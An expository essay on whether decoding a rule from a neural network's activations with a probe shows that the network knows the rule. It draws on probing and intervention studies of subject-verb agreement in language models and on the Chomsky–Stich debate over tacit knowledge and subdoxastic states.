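# Whether decoding a rule from a network's activations shows that the network knows the rule

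## What a probe measures and what knowing a rule might require

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network's internal activity carries. A researcher records the numbers the network computes while it processes an input, then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from those numbers alone. The property might be whether the subject of a sentence is plural, or whether a square on a game board holds a piece.

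Probing began as a diagnostic method. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that researchers now also treat successful decoding as evidence of what a network "represents", from syntax to the beliefs of characters in stories. It is easy to go on to say that the network knows something and, when the decoded property belongs to grammar, logic or physics, that it knows a rule. Whether a probe can support the claim that a network knows a rule, and what else would be needed, depends partly on experiments and partly on what "know" means.

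### Activations and probes

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each word or piece of a word. In the base version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, each list has 768 numbers. The individual numbers don't necessarily mean anything on their own.

The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who compared their classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a network. A thermometer takes a reading without changing what it measures, and the same goes for a probe: it has adjustable numbers of its own, while those of the network stay fixed. For a property with two possible values, a linear probe computes

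p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The activation h and the probe's weights w are lists of the same length, and w·h is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Adding b shifts this sum up or down. The sigmoid function σ converts the result to a number p between 0 and 1, which can serve as the probability that the property holds.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the network computes (2, 1) at the word "keys" and (−0.4, 1) at the word "key". Let a probe for plural nouns have w = (1.5, −0.5) and b = −0.5. For "keys", the total is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the probe classifies the word as plural. For "key", the total is −0.6 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −1.6, and σ(−1.6) is about 0.17, so the probe classifies it as singular.

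The probe learns w and b through training. The researcher collects activations for many words, labels each one (y = 1 for plural, y = 0 for singular), starts from arbitrary weights and corrects them repeatedly. In the standard procedure, each correction to w is proportional to (y − p)h, so the weights change a lot after a confident mistake and hardly at all after a confident correct answer. Training produces a flat boundary through the space of activations, with the plurals on one side if it succeeds.

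The researcher then scores the probe on examples that were not used to train it. The score means little without comparisons. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) trained probes, slightly more complex than linear ones, to recover the number of a sentence's main subject from one list of numbers standing for the whole sentence. They used 100,000 sentences for training and 10,000 for testing, half singular and half plural, so guessing would score 50%. The probe reached about 90% on a network trained to translate English into French. But it reached 86% on the same kind of network with random weights, fed with ready-made word vectors, and 82% on an average of the sentence's word vectors, which ignores word order. These scores are high because the subject's number was also the majority number in about three quarters of the test sentences,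 so a probe can score well above 50% without anything having identified the subject.

Low scores are ambiguous too. When a linear probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that no flat boundary separates, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes for both grammatical and other structure. A more complex probe might find it, but that probe might also be computing the rule itself instead of reading it from the activations.

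With those cautions, a network encodes a property when a probe can decode the property from its activations. This is a modest claim, similar to the one neuroscientists make about brains when they use a scan to decode what a person is looking at. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) introduces probes with that comparison. In one of its examples, a probe that Bürger and colleagues trained on Llama-3-8B, a small language model, sorted unambiguous truths from falsehoods with 94% accuracy. The probe classifies each statement but does not provide a rule for telling truth from falsehood.

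### A rule and the values it relates

In English, a present-tense verb agrees in number with its subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". In any given sentence, the subject and the verb are each singular or plural, and the rule requires these two values to match. A probe applied to the activation at "keys" recovers one of the values, the number of the subject. Doing this successfully a thousand times recovers a thousand values, but not the requirement that subject and verb match.

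Probes target values rather than the rule itself because a classifier needs examples with different labels, and the agreement rule holds for every correct English sentence. Researchers could train a probe to separate sentences that obey the rule from sentences that break it, but its output would still be about a single sentence, namely whether that sentence is well formed.

Networks that follow different rules can also encode the same values. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) describes an experiment in which transformers, the type of network behind current language models, had to turn past-tense sentences into the present tense. For "My newt near the elephants ran", the answer is "runs" if the verb agrees with the subject and "run" if it agrees with the most recent noun. Only the test examples included cases where the two rules gave different answers. The transformers systematically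 followed the linear rule, which makes the verb agree with the most recent noun. A probe could still find that "newt" is singular and "elephants" plural in such a network, and it could find exactly the same in a network that follows the correct rule.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, divide machine understanding into three tiers: concepts, facts that connect concepts, and principles that unify many facts. They reserve the top tier for a network that no longer relies on a collection of memorized facts and has developed a circuit that connects them. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a computation. An ordinary probing result bears on the bottom tier, and even there Beckmann and Queloz look beyond correlation for signs that changing the internal feature changes what the model writes.

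### Four claims about one network

Suppose a language model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". Based on this and similar successes, one might make at least four claims about the model, each attributing more to it than the one before.

The weakest requirement is that the network conforms to the agreement rule, meaning that it behaves as the rule requires, whatever the inner cause. A cyclist rounding a corner conforms to a set of equations in this sense. Easy sentences are a poor test of conformity because a network can get them right using a shortcut. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time, to predict the number of an upcoming verb. It was wrong on only 0.83% of their Wikipedia examples, but a version given only the nouns, in order, still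 got around 95% right, because the subject is so often next to its verb. A better test uses phrases like "keys to the cabinet", where the last noun before the verb differs in number from the subject. Matching the verb to the most recent noun would give the wrong answer in all of these cases, whereas the network was wrong in about 6% of them.

So that network was not just using the shortcut, but it might have been using several others. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) suggests, based on the pattern of agreement errors in language models, that they may rely on narrower patterns instead of one general rule. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026) treats the question as open for grammar tests in general. A network that performs well could be using a rule, a set of heuristics or memorized examples.

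A second claim is that the network encodes the values the rule mentions. Probes test this claim. Unlike the first claim, it concerns the inside of the network, but it does not imply the first, because a network could encode the subject's number perfectly and still produce the wrong verb. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train the network on one task and the probe, separately, on another, so the probe's success establishes a correlation between activations and a property but does not show whether the network's output depends on that property. Belinkov cites an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on data where some property had the same value in every example, so that it could not help with the task. They found that probes could sometimes decode the property anyway.

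The warning has become standard; *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) repeats it in its account of the method. Recent evidence suggests that a property's decodability and its relevance to prediction can change differently during training. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) examined two language models at 19 points in their training. They measured how well probes could decode each of twelve properties, and to what extent the model's prediction error was especially sensitive to changes along the directions the probes had found. Probe scores mostly rose and levelled off, but for several properties the sensitivity rose, peaked and fell. A property's probe score can therefore stay steady while its relation to the model's predictions changes.

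Third, one might claim that the network uses the encoded values through a mechanism that matches the rule. A network uses a property if its outputs depend causally on that property. One can test this with an intervention, a deliberate change to the network's activations or weights to see how the output changes. In the toy example, one would let the network process "The keys to the cabinet", replace the activation (2, 1) at "keys" with (−0.4, 1), leave the rest alone, and see whether "are" changes to "is". Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, did something close to this with BERT. They used probes to find the directions that separate singular from plural subjects and moved activations from one side to the other. At some layers, this made BERT choose the wrong verb form most of the time.

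A network that uses grammatical number may still not follow the agreement rule, because it could make the verb agree with the most recent noun instead of the subject. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) say that a mechanism matches the rule only if it recognizes and stores the subject's number, carries that information to the place where the verb is due, and favours the corresponding verb form. In Pythia-1b, an open language model, they identified a circuit that does this with 18 neurons and one attention head (a component that moves information from one word position to another). Ten of the neurons act at the subject, the head carries the information to the position just before the verb, and the other eight neurons act there.

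When Yao and colleagues replaced the circuit's activations with their averages, the model lost 78% of its preference for the correct verb form. When they instead used activations from a matching sentence whose subject had the opposite number, the preference moved 83% of the way to the other form. They had found the circuit using sentences like "The keys to the cabinet", and it did about as well on sentences with relative clauses and on text from Wikipedia, though it failed on some sentences with an added adverb. They do not consider it the model's whole agreement mechanism. These results are far better evidence than a probe score. There is still some room to disagree about how general a mechanism must be to count as matching a rule, since one that failed on enough kinds of sentences would start to look like a list of special cases.

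The fourth claim is that the network knows the rule. No further measurement obviously corresponds to it.

### What knowledge ordinarily requires

On the traditional analysis, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, a person knows something if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described cases of justified true belief that intuitively fall short of knowledge. A familiar example of this kind is reading the correct time from a clock that stopped twelve hours earlier. Philosophers have debated the problem ever since, and PhilPapers, a directory of philosophical writing, lists the debate as *The Gettier Problem*. Some replace justification with a requirement that the belief come from a reliable process. Most agree that knowledge requires truth, belief and some form of warrant, meaning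 whatever separates knowing from being right by luck.

Two of these conditions, truth and warrant, are relatively easy for a network to meet. English verbs do agree with their subjects, and someone who thinks of warrant as reliability could argue that training on a great deal of English is a fairly dependable way to arrive at the right rule. The belief condition is harder to apply, because it is unclear what it would mean for a circuit of 18 neurons and an attention head, or for the network that contains it, to believe that verbs agree with their subjects.

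The same difficulty arose earlier with human speakers. In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky claimed that every speaker of a language knows its grammar, including principles far more abstract than agreement. The philosopher Stephen Stich observed in 1971 that people who know something in the everyday sense have usually thought about it at some time, will say so if asked, and can at least understand a sentence that expresses it. Most speakers meet none of these conditions for most of the rules in a linguist's grammar. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, the term "tacit knowledge" came into use to mark this difference. It means knowledge of a rule that the knower cannot state and usually cannot bring to mind.

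The term "tacit knowledge" does little to explain what a fluent speaker knows. A cyclist conforms to the equations of motion without being able to state them, yet hardly anyone would say she tacitly knows mechanics. Conforming to a rule without being able to state it is therefore no sign of tacit knowledge, and defenders of the idea need to explain what the speaker has that the cyclist lacks. Many language models can state the subject-verb agreement rule on request, which some fluent speakers cannot do, but this ability may have nothing to do with the components that select "are" after "keys".

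Even a complete causal account of how a network handles agreement might therefore leave the fourth claim undecided. The rule might accurately describe the mechanism without the network knowing it. Or the network might contain a state that represents the rule but isn't the kind of state that can be a belief. Which of these doubts can experiments remove, and which depend on what we count as knowledge?

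## The competent speaker and the grammar that describes him

Stich's doubt, that a rule might be true of someone who doesn't know it, was a response to Chomsky. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky wrote that every speaker of a language "has mastered and internalized a generative grammar". A generative grammar is a system of rules that assigns a structure to every sentence of the language, explicitly enough that the reader doesn't need to rely on intuition. Chomsky distinguished competence, the speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of the language in real situations, with its false starts and lapses of memory.

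Chomsky did not expect speakers to be able to state the rules. He thought that most of what a grammar deals with cannot even become conscious, and that people can be wrong about what they know of their language just as they can be wrong about how they see. For example, most people who hear "I had a book stolen" notice only one meaning, that somebody took the speaker's book. It can also mean that the speaker got somebody to steal a book, or that the speaker succeeded in stealing one (compare "I almost had a book stolen, but they caught me"). Given the right context, listeners accept the other meanings at once, and Chomsky held that this teaches them nothing new about English.

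A subtler pair is "I persuaded John to leave" and "I expected John to leave", which look alike. But expecting a specialist to examine John is the same as expecting John to be examined by a specialist, whereas persuading a specialist to examine John is different from persuading John to be examined by a specialist. Chomsky could find no English grammar that pointed out this difference, and his own earlier sketches had missed it too. Speakers had always understood both kinds of sentence, so one might conclude that they had been relying on rules that no linguist had yet written down.

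Chomsky acknowledged that he used "grammar" both for the speaker's internal "theory of his language" and for the linguist's account of it. Stich spends much of his argument distinguishing the two.

### What there is to know

Stich (1971), in *What Every Speaker Knows*, answers the question implied by his title with "nothing, or at least nothing interesting". He grants that competent speakers know how to speak, but denies that there is any fact about the language they must all know to count as competent. He has no objection to linguists writing grammars, which he regards as theories whose main data are speakers' judgments, for example that one sentence is ambiguous or that another is the passive of a third.

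Someone who thinks speakers do know such facts could have three kinds in mind: universals that hold for all human languages, the rules of the speaker's own language, or the consequences of those rules for particular sentences. Stich illustrates the rules with one that turns active sentences into passive ones:

NP₁ – Aux – V – NP₂ ⇒ NP₂ – Aux + be + en – V – by + NP₁

NP stands for a noun phrase, Aux for an auxiliary verb, V for a verb, and "en" for the ending that makes a past participle. If NP₁ is "the dog", Aux is "will", V is "chase" and NP₂ is "the cat", the rule converts "The dog will chase the cat" into "The cat will be chased by the dog". Someone who knows the rule knows that English forms passives in this general way, while someone who knows only that these two sentences are related as active and passive knows a consequence of the rule. A corresponding universal might be that the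 grammar of every human language contains rules of this type, which linguists call transformations.

Each kind of knowledge had defenders. Chomsky attributed tacit knowledge of the universals to children learning to speak. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1969 that speakers have general knowledge of rules. Gilbert Harman, a critic of Chomsky, had rejected that idea in 1967 but accepted that speakers have something like tacit knowledge of the grammar's output, such as which sentences are ambiguous and which strings of words are unacceptable.

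### Fitting a theory and knowing it

A biologist's theory might accurately predict how a child's body will grow under many conditions without the child knowing any of the theory. Similarly, even if a grammar correctly describes a speaker's judgments, the speaker may not know the grammar.

To settle that, Stich compares the speaker with people who uncontroversially know something. If the differences are large, he asks whether calling the speaker's condition "knowledge" would still explain something otherwise unexplained. If not, he concludes that the word is inappropriate. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who attributes tacit knowledge, but does not rule it out.

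The differences are large. Speakers do not recognize the rules of a modern grammar, and some could not understand them even if a linguist explained them patiently. Barrios later based an argument on this point in *Knowledge of Grammar and Concept Possession*. English speakers reject "John's mother likes himself". Linguists have explained this with a rule about where a word like "himself" must find its antecedent, and stating the rule requires technical concepts such as "c-command", a relation between positions in a sentence's tree structure. Barrios argues that nobody can believe a rule without having the concepts in it, and that ordinary speakers lack these concepts. He cites children with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, who typically score between 50 and 70 on IQ tests but judge such sentences accurately.

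None of this would surprise a defender of tacit knowledge. Johnston (1977), in *What Might Speakers "Tacitly Know"?*, points out that people who know something only tacitly will, by definition, not have thought about it or assert it. She adds that Stich can show at most that some speakers have never understood the rules, not that they never could. In her view, his case therefore depends entirely on the claim that attributing tacit knowledge to speakers explains nothing. That seems right, although the differences would regain some weight if Barrios's argument succeeds.

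Stich supports the claim with a comparison to projectiles. A theory of their motion predicts a cannonball's path from facts such as its initial speed and direction. Adding that the cannonball tacitly knows the theory would posit a very odd case of knowledge and leave the predicted path unchanged. Stich thinks the same holds for children and linguistic universals. Evidence for or against a theory of how children are disposed to learn languages counts equally whether or not one adds that they know the theory.

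In his defence, Chomsky also argued that a predisposition of this kind was what the rationalist philosophers of the seventeenth century had meant by "innate knowledge". Stich replies that philosophers often give familiar words unfamiliar senses, and that he is concerned with knowledge in the ordinary sense. He adds, following Nagel, that the rationalists were interested in necessary truths, whose opposites are unimaginable, while the universals of language could easily have been different.

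### Nagel's patients and Fodor's machines

Nagel accepted that attributions of unconscious knowledge need justification, and he thought psychoanalysis showed how to justify them. A good analyst credits a patient with an unconscious belief only if the belief would explain the patient's behaviour and the patient could eventually acknowledge it "from the inside", not just by observing his own behaviour as a stranger might. According to Nagel, accurate statements of grammatical rules often produce the same recognition in people who have conformed to those rules for years.

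Stich accepts Nagel's test but denies that grammar passes it. To check a rule from a modern grammar, a speaker has to work out what it implies for particular sentences and compare the results with her own judgments, as a linguist would. She never has the experience of having known the rule all along. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that some rules do produce this experience. Subject-verb agreement might be one of them, though anyone who learned the rule at school may just be remembering the lesson. Nagel's test would then count a speaker as knowing the simple rules but not the abstract ones, even if both belonged to one system and affected her speech in the same way. That would be a problem for anyone who wanted the test to show that speakers know their grammar.

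In 1968, Jerry Fodor gave an argument for tacit knowledge that does not depend on recognition. Suppose a woman can tie her shoes but can't explain how, and the best possible machine simulation of her shoe-tying runs through a certain sequence of instructions. Fodor concludes that she tacitly knows those instructions. He relies on the familiar principle of inferring like causes from like effects. The instructions cause the machine's behaviour, so something similar probably causes hers.

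Stich thinks this view has several problems but sets them aside, because even if Fodor were right, it would not follow that speakers know a grammar. Fodor's principle covers instructions for doing something, and grammatical rules are not instructions. The passive rule, for example, relates two structures, but it does not help a listener find the subject of a sentence or decide whether a string of words is a sentence. For any given grammar, indefinitely many procedures could do these tasks. One might use the rules to generate candidate sentences until one matched what the listener had heard, while another might not use them at all. Speakers who tacitly knew the best procedure would not thereby know the grammar.

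Chomsky insisted in *Aspects* that a generative grammar is not a model of a speaker or a hearer, so he could hardly object to the premise. But he also expected any reasonable model of language use to include the grammar as a basic component. If that is true, speakers follow a procedure that consults the rules, and Fodor's argument might still show that they know the grammar, as part of a larger set of instructions. Stich's reply shows that Fodor's argument doesn't establish that speakers consult the rules, but it leaves open the possibility that they do.

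Johnston finds a different gap in Fodor's argument. Several incompatible grammars may fit all of a speaker's judgments equally well, in addition to there being many procedures for each grammar. Without a principled way to choose among the grammars, we can conclude at most that the speaker tacitly knows one of them, and we can't say which.

### The Bedouin at the wadi

Harman's more modest proposal is the hardest for Stich to reject. English speakers can tell sentences from non-sentences, so surely they know that "Mary had a little lamb" is grammatical.

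Stich answers with a story about a Bedouin who knows the way from an oasis to a village. At the wadi, a dry riverbed, he turns 30 degrees north by northwest without ever having thought about it. If he understands angles and compass points, it is natural to say he knows that one must turn 30 degrees north by northwest there. But if he understands neither, he wouldn't even understand a question about it, and it is tempting to say he doesn't know this. Speakers without linguistic training are in much the same position. When a linguist gives them a few examples of "something you could say" and asks which other strings belong on the list, they may sort the strings perfectly well with no concept of grammaticality.

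A natural reply, which Stich makes on his opponent's behalf, is that the Bedouin at least knows that you turn *this way*, as he can show by turning, and that the speaker similarly knows that this string is like those ones. Stich accepts that speakers often have this knowledge once a linguist has asked them, so he and his opponent now disagree about when they acquired it. His opponent thinks they acquired it while learning the language and have had it ever since. Stich thinks they usually acquire it on hearing the sentence, much as people find out how a wine tastes by tasting it. On his account, children acquire a capacity to gain such knowledge, and this capacity is not itself knowledge that anything is the case.

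He admits that his conviction here "far outruns" his arguments, but he offers one argument. It is always fair to ask what justifies a long-standing belief, but someone who says that two colour patches look alike to her needs no further evidence. Judgments about sentences are like the report about colours. People asked why one sentence sounds more like a second than a third can only say that it does. If these judgments expressed beliefs that the speakers already held, those would be the only long-standing beliefs that needed no justification.

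This last step isn't decisive, because someone might have known a fact for years and forgotten the evidence for it. A more straightforward reason to side with Stich about timing is the number of sentences involved. Tienson (1983), in *Linguistic Competence*, cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are at least 10²⁰ English sentences twenty words long. Nobody could store a separate verdict on each of them, the way people remember telephone numbers, so speakers must produce most of their knowledge of particular sentences on the spot.

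The same distinction applies to probes. When a language model processes "The keys to the cabinet", a probe that classifies the activation at "keys" as plural has detected something the model computed during that run. The model retains only its weights between sentences, so they are the better counterpart of the speaker's lasting capacity. A probing result could therefore be sound and still fit Stich's view, in which a competent speaker can make judgments without any standing knowledge of the rules behind them.

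### Tacit deduction and "cognizing"

Tienson's argument also creates a difficulty for Stich. If speakers produce new knowledge whenever they hear a new sentence, something in them must produce it, and knowledge of the rules is an obvious candidate. "Tacit Knowledge", a 1973 article by Graves, Katz and four co-authors, defended this idea against Stich. Johnston reconstructs the argument as follows. A speaker knows that a certain sentence has a certain grammatical property, which follows from a rule of her grammar. The only explanation of how she knows this is that she unconsciously deduced it from the rule. A deduction yields knowledge only if its premises are known, so she must know the rule.

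Tienson's example "Time flies" shows why people seem to infer meanings from what they already know about English. Most people hear the cliché, but the words could also be an order to an official at an insect race to time the flies. People can see this second meaning after only a hint about the setting, without being taught it.

The weak point is the claim that deduction is the only possible explanation. Stich's own account is an alternative because it treats these judgments as perceptual, and perceptual judgments need no premises. Johnston again objects that incompatible sets of rules could imply the same judgments. I find this easiest to picture with Tienson's comparison of two machines.

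A general-purpose computer could run a program that contains the rules of a grammar and derives sentences from them. A special-purpose machine could be built to produce the same sentences without containing the rules or deducing the sentences from anything. A pocket calculator works this way. One of its circuits takes 0 and 0 and gives 0, but the calculator doesn't contain a statement that 0 plus 0 is 0. Tienson thinks it is an empirical question which machine a speaker resembles. He suspects the special-purpose one, because Chomsky himself held that human beings are specially equipped for language.

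Chomsky responded by suggesting that anyone who objects to the word "knowledge" can say instead that speakers "cognize" their grammar. Higginbotham (1982), in *Noam Chomsky's Linguistic Theory*, reports this suggestion but denies that the dispute is only about words. Chomsky's research programme requires that saying a person has a particular grammar be a true or false description of her cognitive state. Higginbotham considers it a further and real question whether having a grammar amounts to knowing it, though one less important for linguists.

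Chomsky (1980), in *Rules and representations*, treats cognitive structures as "mental organs" that the natural sciences might study. A review of the book of the same name in The New York Review of Books explains that even an infant who has not begun to speak "cognizes" grammar, in the sense that it has the appropriate modules ready for experience to trigger. Collins (2022), in *Chomsky, Cognizing, and Tacit Knowledge*, argues that linguists in this tradition had always used "knowledge" only to pick out the phenomena they wanted to explain, without assuming that the explanation would involve knowledge of facts.

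On that reading, Stich was attacking a claim that Chomsky never needed. But anyone who accepts this reading also concedes much of what Stich wanted, because the remaining hypothesis is about structures inside the speaker and could be true even if nobody knows the rules in the ordinary sense. Philosophers have continued to argue about that hypothesis. Slezak (2007) complains that Michael Devitt's more recent case against internally represented grammars repeats an objection that Quine and Stich made in the early 1970s.

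### Looking inside

Stich's charge that tacit knowledge explains nothing is strongest when speakers' judgments are the only evidence. Suppose one linguist holds that a speaker's judgments merely fit a grammar, and another holds that they are produced by an internal state that embodies the grammar. If both use the same grammar, they will predict the same judgments, so collecting more judgments will not support the second linguist's view over the first's.

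Evidence about a system's internal workings can distinguish the two hypotheses. Someone who opened up Tienson's general-purpose computer might find the passive rule at a particular place in the program. Deleting it should stop the machine from producing passives but leave most other sentences unchanged. If the machine's output merely fit the grammar, there would be no reason to expect this. A cannonball, by contrast, has no component that an engineer could alter to make it obey a different law of motion. The comparison between speakers and projectiles therefore holds only as long as nobody has found a relevant difference between their internal workings.

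Researchers can already do this kind of work on language models, as Yao and colleagues did when they intervened on the agreement circuit in Pythia-1b. Attributing an internal mechanism to the model clearly explains something here, because a description of its verb choices alone would not have predicted which components could change them.

It is unclear whether attributing *knowledge* to the network adds anything to the explanation. Stich could accept every detail of the circuit and still ask what anyone adds by saying that Pythia-1b knows the agreement rule, since the experiment would come out the same way whether or not one said so. To answer him, a defender of tacit knowledge needs to explain which mechanisms count as knowledge and why grouping them together is useful. More measurements of the same circuit won't answer either question.

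There may also be a limit to how precisely internal evidence can identify a rule. In *Functionalism and tacit knowledge of grammar*, Balcarras considers the view that cognizing a grammar means being in a computational state that plays a certain role. He argues that any state meeting the conditions for one grammar also meets them for many conflicting grammars, so there is no single grammar that the speaker cognizes. This threatens claims about a whole grammar more than it threatens the choice between two simple rules that give different answers for some sentences, such as agreement with the subject and agreement with the nearest noun. When two sets of rules give the same answers for every sentence, as in Quine's challenge to Chomsky, behaviour can't distinguish them, and the choice between them depends largely on what counts as the same internal cause.

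Stich stopped insisting on the point about explanation. Stich (1978) recalls having "badgered" Chomsky about tacit knowledge, then grants for the sake of argument that a child who learns a language comes to represent its grammar internally. In another article that year, he argues that even a rule stored in the head may not be a belief.

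## The stored rule that takes no part in reasoning

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, argues that even if English speakers had the rules of their grammar stored in their heads, and these rules helped to produce their judgments about sentences, the speakers still would not believe the rules. He suspects that the supposition is false, and he calls one simple version of it, in which a listener tests a string of words by trying to derive it from stored rules, "wildly implausible". But granting it makes his case harder to answer than his comparison of speakers with projectiles, because better evidence that the rules are stored would not count against it. Finding the agreement rule written out in a network's weights would only establish what Stich already grants for the sake of argument.

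Stich called a psychological state "subdoxastic", from the Greek word for belief, if it helps to cause beliefs but isn't one itself. Philosophers had long relied on a category like this without studying it. People infer many of their beliefs from other beliefs, but this has to stop somewhere, so some beliefs must arise in another way. If you see a pig a few metres away, you come to believe that there is a pig nearby. Many philosophers would say that you didn't infer this from another belief, though something in your visual system led to it. Stich asked why we are so sure that this something wasn't also a belief, and he found two reasons, which he called access and inferential integration.

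### Access

A normal, cooperative adult who believes something will generally say it is true when asked, and can usually also say that she believes it. Toddlers can often do the first but not the second, so these are separate abilities. Someone who is paralysed or wants to deceive the questioner may say nothing, but the question will still tend to bring the belief to mind.

Stich's account of access allows for the unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis, which seem to be an exception. He treats access as a matter of what would happen under suitable conditions, one of which is that no mechanism blocks the usual route from belief to awareness. A patient with a repressed belief would have access to it if the block were removed.

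Speakers don't seem to have this kind of access to their grammar. They can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones without being able to say how, and if a linguist states the rule, they don't agree with it as they would with something they already believed. Knowledge of meaning may be different. Waights Hickman argues that speakers' knowledge of semantic facts and principles is rationally accessible, and therefore calls it implicit rather than tacit.

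Stich also gives an example from vision, which may suit readers who doubt that grammars are stored in the head. Bela Julesz showed people two patterns of random black and white dots, one to each eye, on a grid of 100 by 100 cells. When the patterns were identical, people saw no depth. When Julesz shifted a section of one pattern sideways, that section seemed to be in front of the rest or behind it, depending on the direction of the shift. The dots were random, so neither pattern alone contained any clue to depth. The visual system must have registered the difference between the two images, called binocular disparity, but viewers could say only that some dots looked nearer than others.

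Here it is hard to deny that the information is inside the viewer. It is about particular dots, not a general rule, so the category of subdoxastic states covers the kind of thing that probes usually decode, such as whether the subject of a particular sentence is singular or plural.

A third example shows why access isn't enough. The psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a young woman, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly found her more attractive in the retouched one but generally couldn't identify any difference. Some might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them. That makes the state that registered pupil size look rather like an ordinary belief, since most of our beliefs are out of mind until something reminds us of them.

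Stich thinks this state is intuitively not a belief, though he admits the intuition is weaker here than in the other two cases. A woman asked for her mother's maiden name recalls something she has believed all along. But asking one of Hess's subjects about the pupils probably leads him to form a new belief, even if the state that was already influencing him contributes to it. Stich needs his second mark to justify describing the two cases differently.

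### If r, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken

Beliefs combine to produce other beliefs. Someone who believes p, and then comes to believe that if p then q, may well conclude that q. Because a conditional can link any two claims, almost any belief can help to produce almost any other, through a vast number of possible inferences. Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" for this reason. He doesn't mean that people draw every available conclusion or always reason well.

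Now let r be a rule that a speaker's language system stores. Suppose that she has also come to believe that if r, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. Both premises of a very short argument are now in her head:

- r (stored in her language system)
- If r, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken (believed)

She does not conclude that Chomsky is seriously mistaken. A linguist who believes r and accepts the same conditional will probably draw that conclusion, whether or not r is true.

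The linguist presumably has the rules of her own language stored too, and Stich uses this to contrast storing a rule with believing it in a single person. She might believe that no transformational rule has a certain feature while her language system stores a rule that has it. The stored rule would not lead her to infer that her generalization is false. If she came to believe the rule, perhaps after months of research, she might well make that inference.

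Stich allows that the stored rule may help to produce beliefs about what somebody has just said, or about whether a sentence is grammatical. He is willing to call these processes inferences, but he argues that their range is narrow. The same is true of vision. A state that registers a slight displacement between two dots can lead directly to beliefs about apparent depth and perhaps a few other things, whereas a *belief* that the dots were displaced could lead to beliefs about almost anything.

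Beliefs also have limited influence on the visual system. You could acquire the belief about the dots from a trustworthy friend or an instrument reading, but probably nothing you believed could put your visual system into the corresponding state. For networks, this suggests testing whether new information can change the stored state, as well as whether the stored state can produce new conclusions.

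It also helps with Hess's subjects. Suppose one of them notices that the woman's earlobes are larger in the retouched photograph. If he believed that the pupils were larger too, he might conclude that several features had been enlarged. The state that registers pupil size won't lead him to this conclusion unless it first causes him to notice the pupils.

Stich suspected that access and integration occur together because a single mechanism produces both. He admitted that he had no argument for this.

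### Representing without believing

Throughout this argument, Stich allows that subdoxastic states represent things. On his account, a state represents that p if it resembles the belief that p in some interesting way, whether in its ordinary causes, some of the inferences it takes part in, or its other effects. He sets no minimum degree of resemblance, and how much is enough depends on the researchers' needs and interests.

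On this account, a successful probe can support a claim about representation fairly easily. An activation that a probe classifies as plural usually occurs when the subject is plural, so it has much the same causes as an attentive reader's belief that the subject is plural. Hao and Linzen's interventions on BERT strengthen the case by showing that the effects are similar too. Moving the activation to the singular side changed the verb, much as a writer would change the verb on realizing that she had misread the subject. But an activation could resemble a belief in both ways and still affect only the choice of a verb.

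Rules are harder to fit into this account, because a rule holds in every sentence and nothing in the input switches it on or off. The step from "the subject is plural" to "the verb should be plural" might resemble a belief in the agreement rule. A circuit that takes this step for many different subjects resembles the belief in one respect. If that is the only resemblance, Stich's account would allow researchers to say that the circuit represents the rule but that nothing in the network believes it.

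### Harman's beliefs about nothing sayable

One could avoid the distinction by counting every state that serves as a premise as a belief. Harman came close to this in *Thought* (1973). He defined mental states by their roles in a functional system. He also thought it easier to tell when people have knowledge than when they have reasoned, so he used what they know and fail to know to work out what reasoning they must have done.

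In one of Harman's examples, Mary's friend Mr Nogot tells her that he owns a Ford and shows her the ownership certificate. She concludes that one of her friends owns a Ford. Nogot's car has just been repossessed, but another friend, Mr Havit, happens to own a Ford. Mary's conclusion is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge. Harman explains this by saying that she reached it through a false intermediate conclusion, that Nogot owns a Ford. His evidence that she took this step is that it would explain why she lacks knowledge, and that evidence doesn't depend on her remembering the step.

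If inference can be identified in this way, much of it may go unnoticed. In passages that Stich quotes, Harman says that a perceiver uses cues such as overlapping surfaces and visible texture to infer how far away an object is. He finds it as natural to say this as to say that a computer infers something. He argues that these inferences start from the stimulation of the retina rather than from how things look, because inference has already helped to determine how things look. Because these stimulations serve as the perceiver's premises, Harman finds "some reason to say that he believes them". By the same reasoning, a grammatical rule that served as a premise in understanding speech would count as a belief.

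Stich accepts much of this. He thinks it plausible that perception involves inference, though for him that depends on how closely the process resembles ordinary reasoning, not on whether the word "inference" sounds natural. But he rejects the principle that only beliefs can take part in inferences, so finding that a stored rule works as a premise does not settle whether it is a belief.

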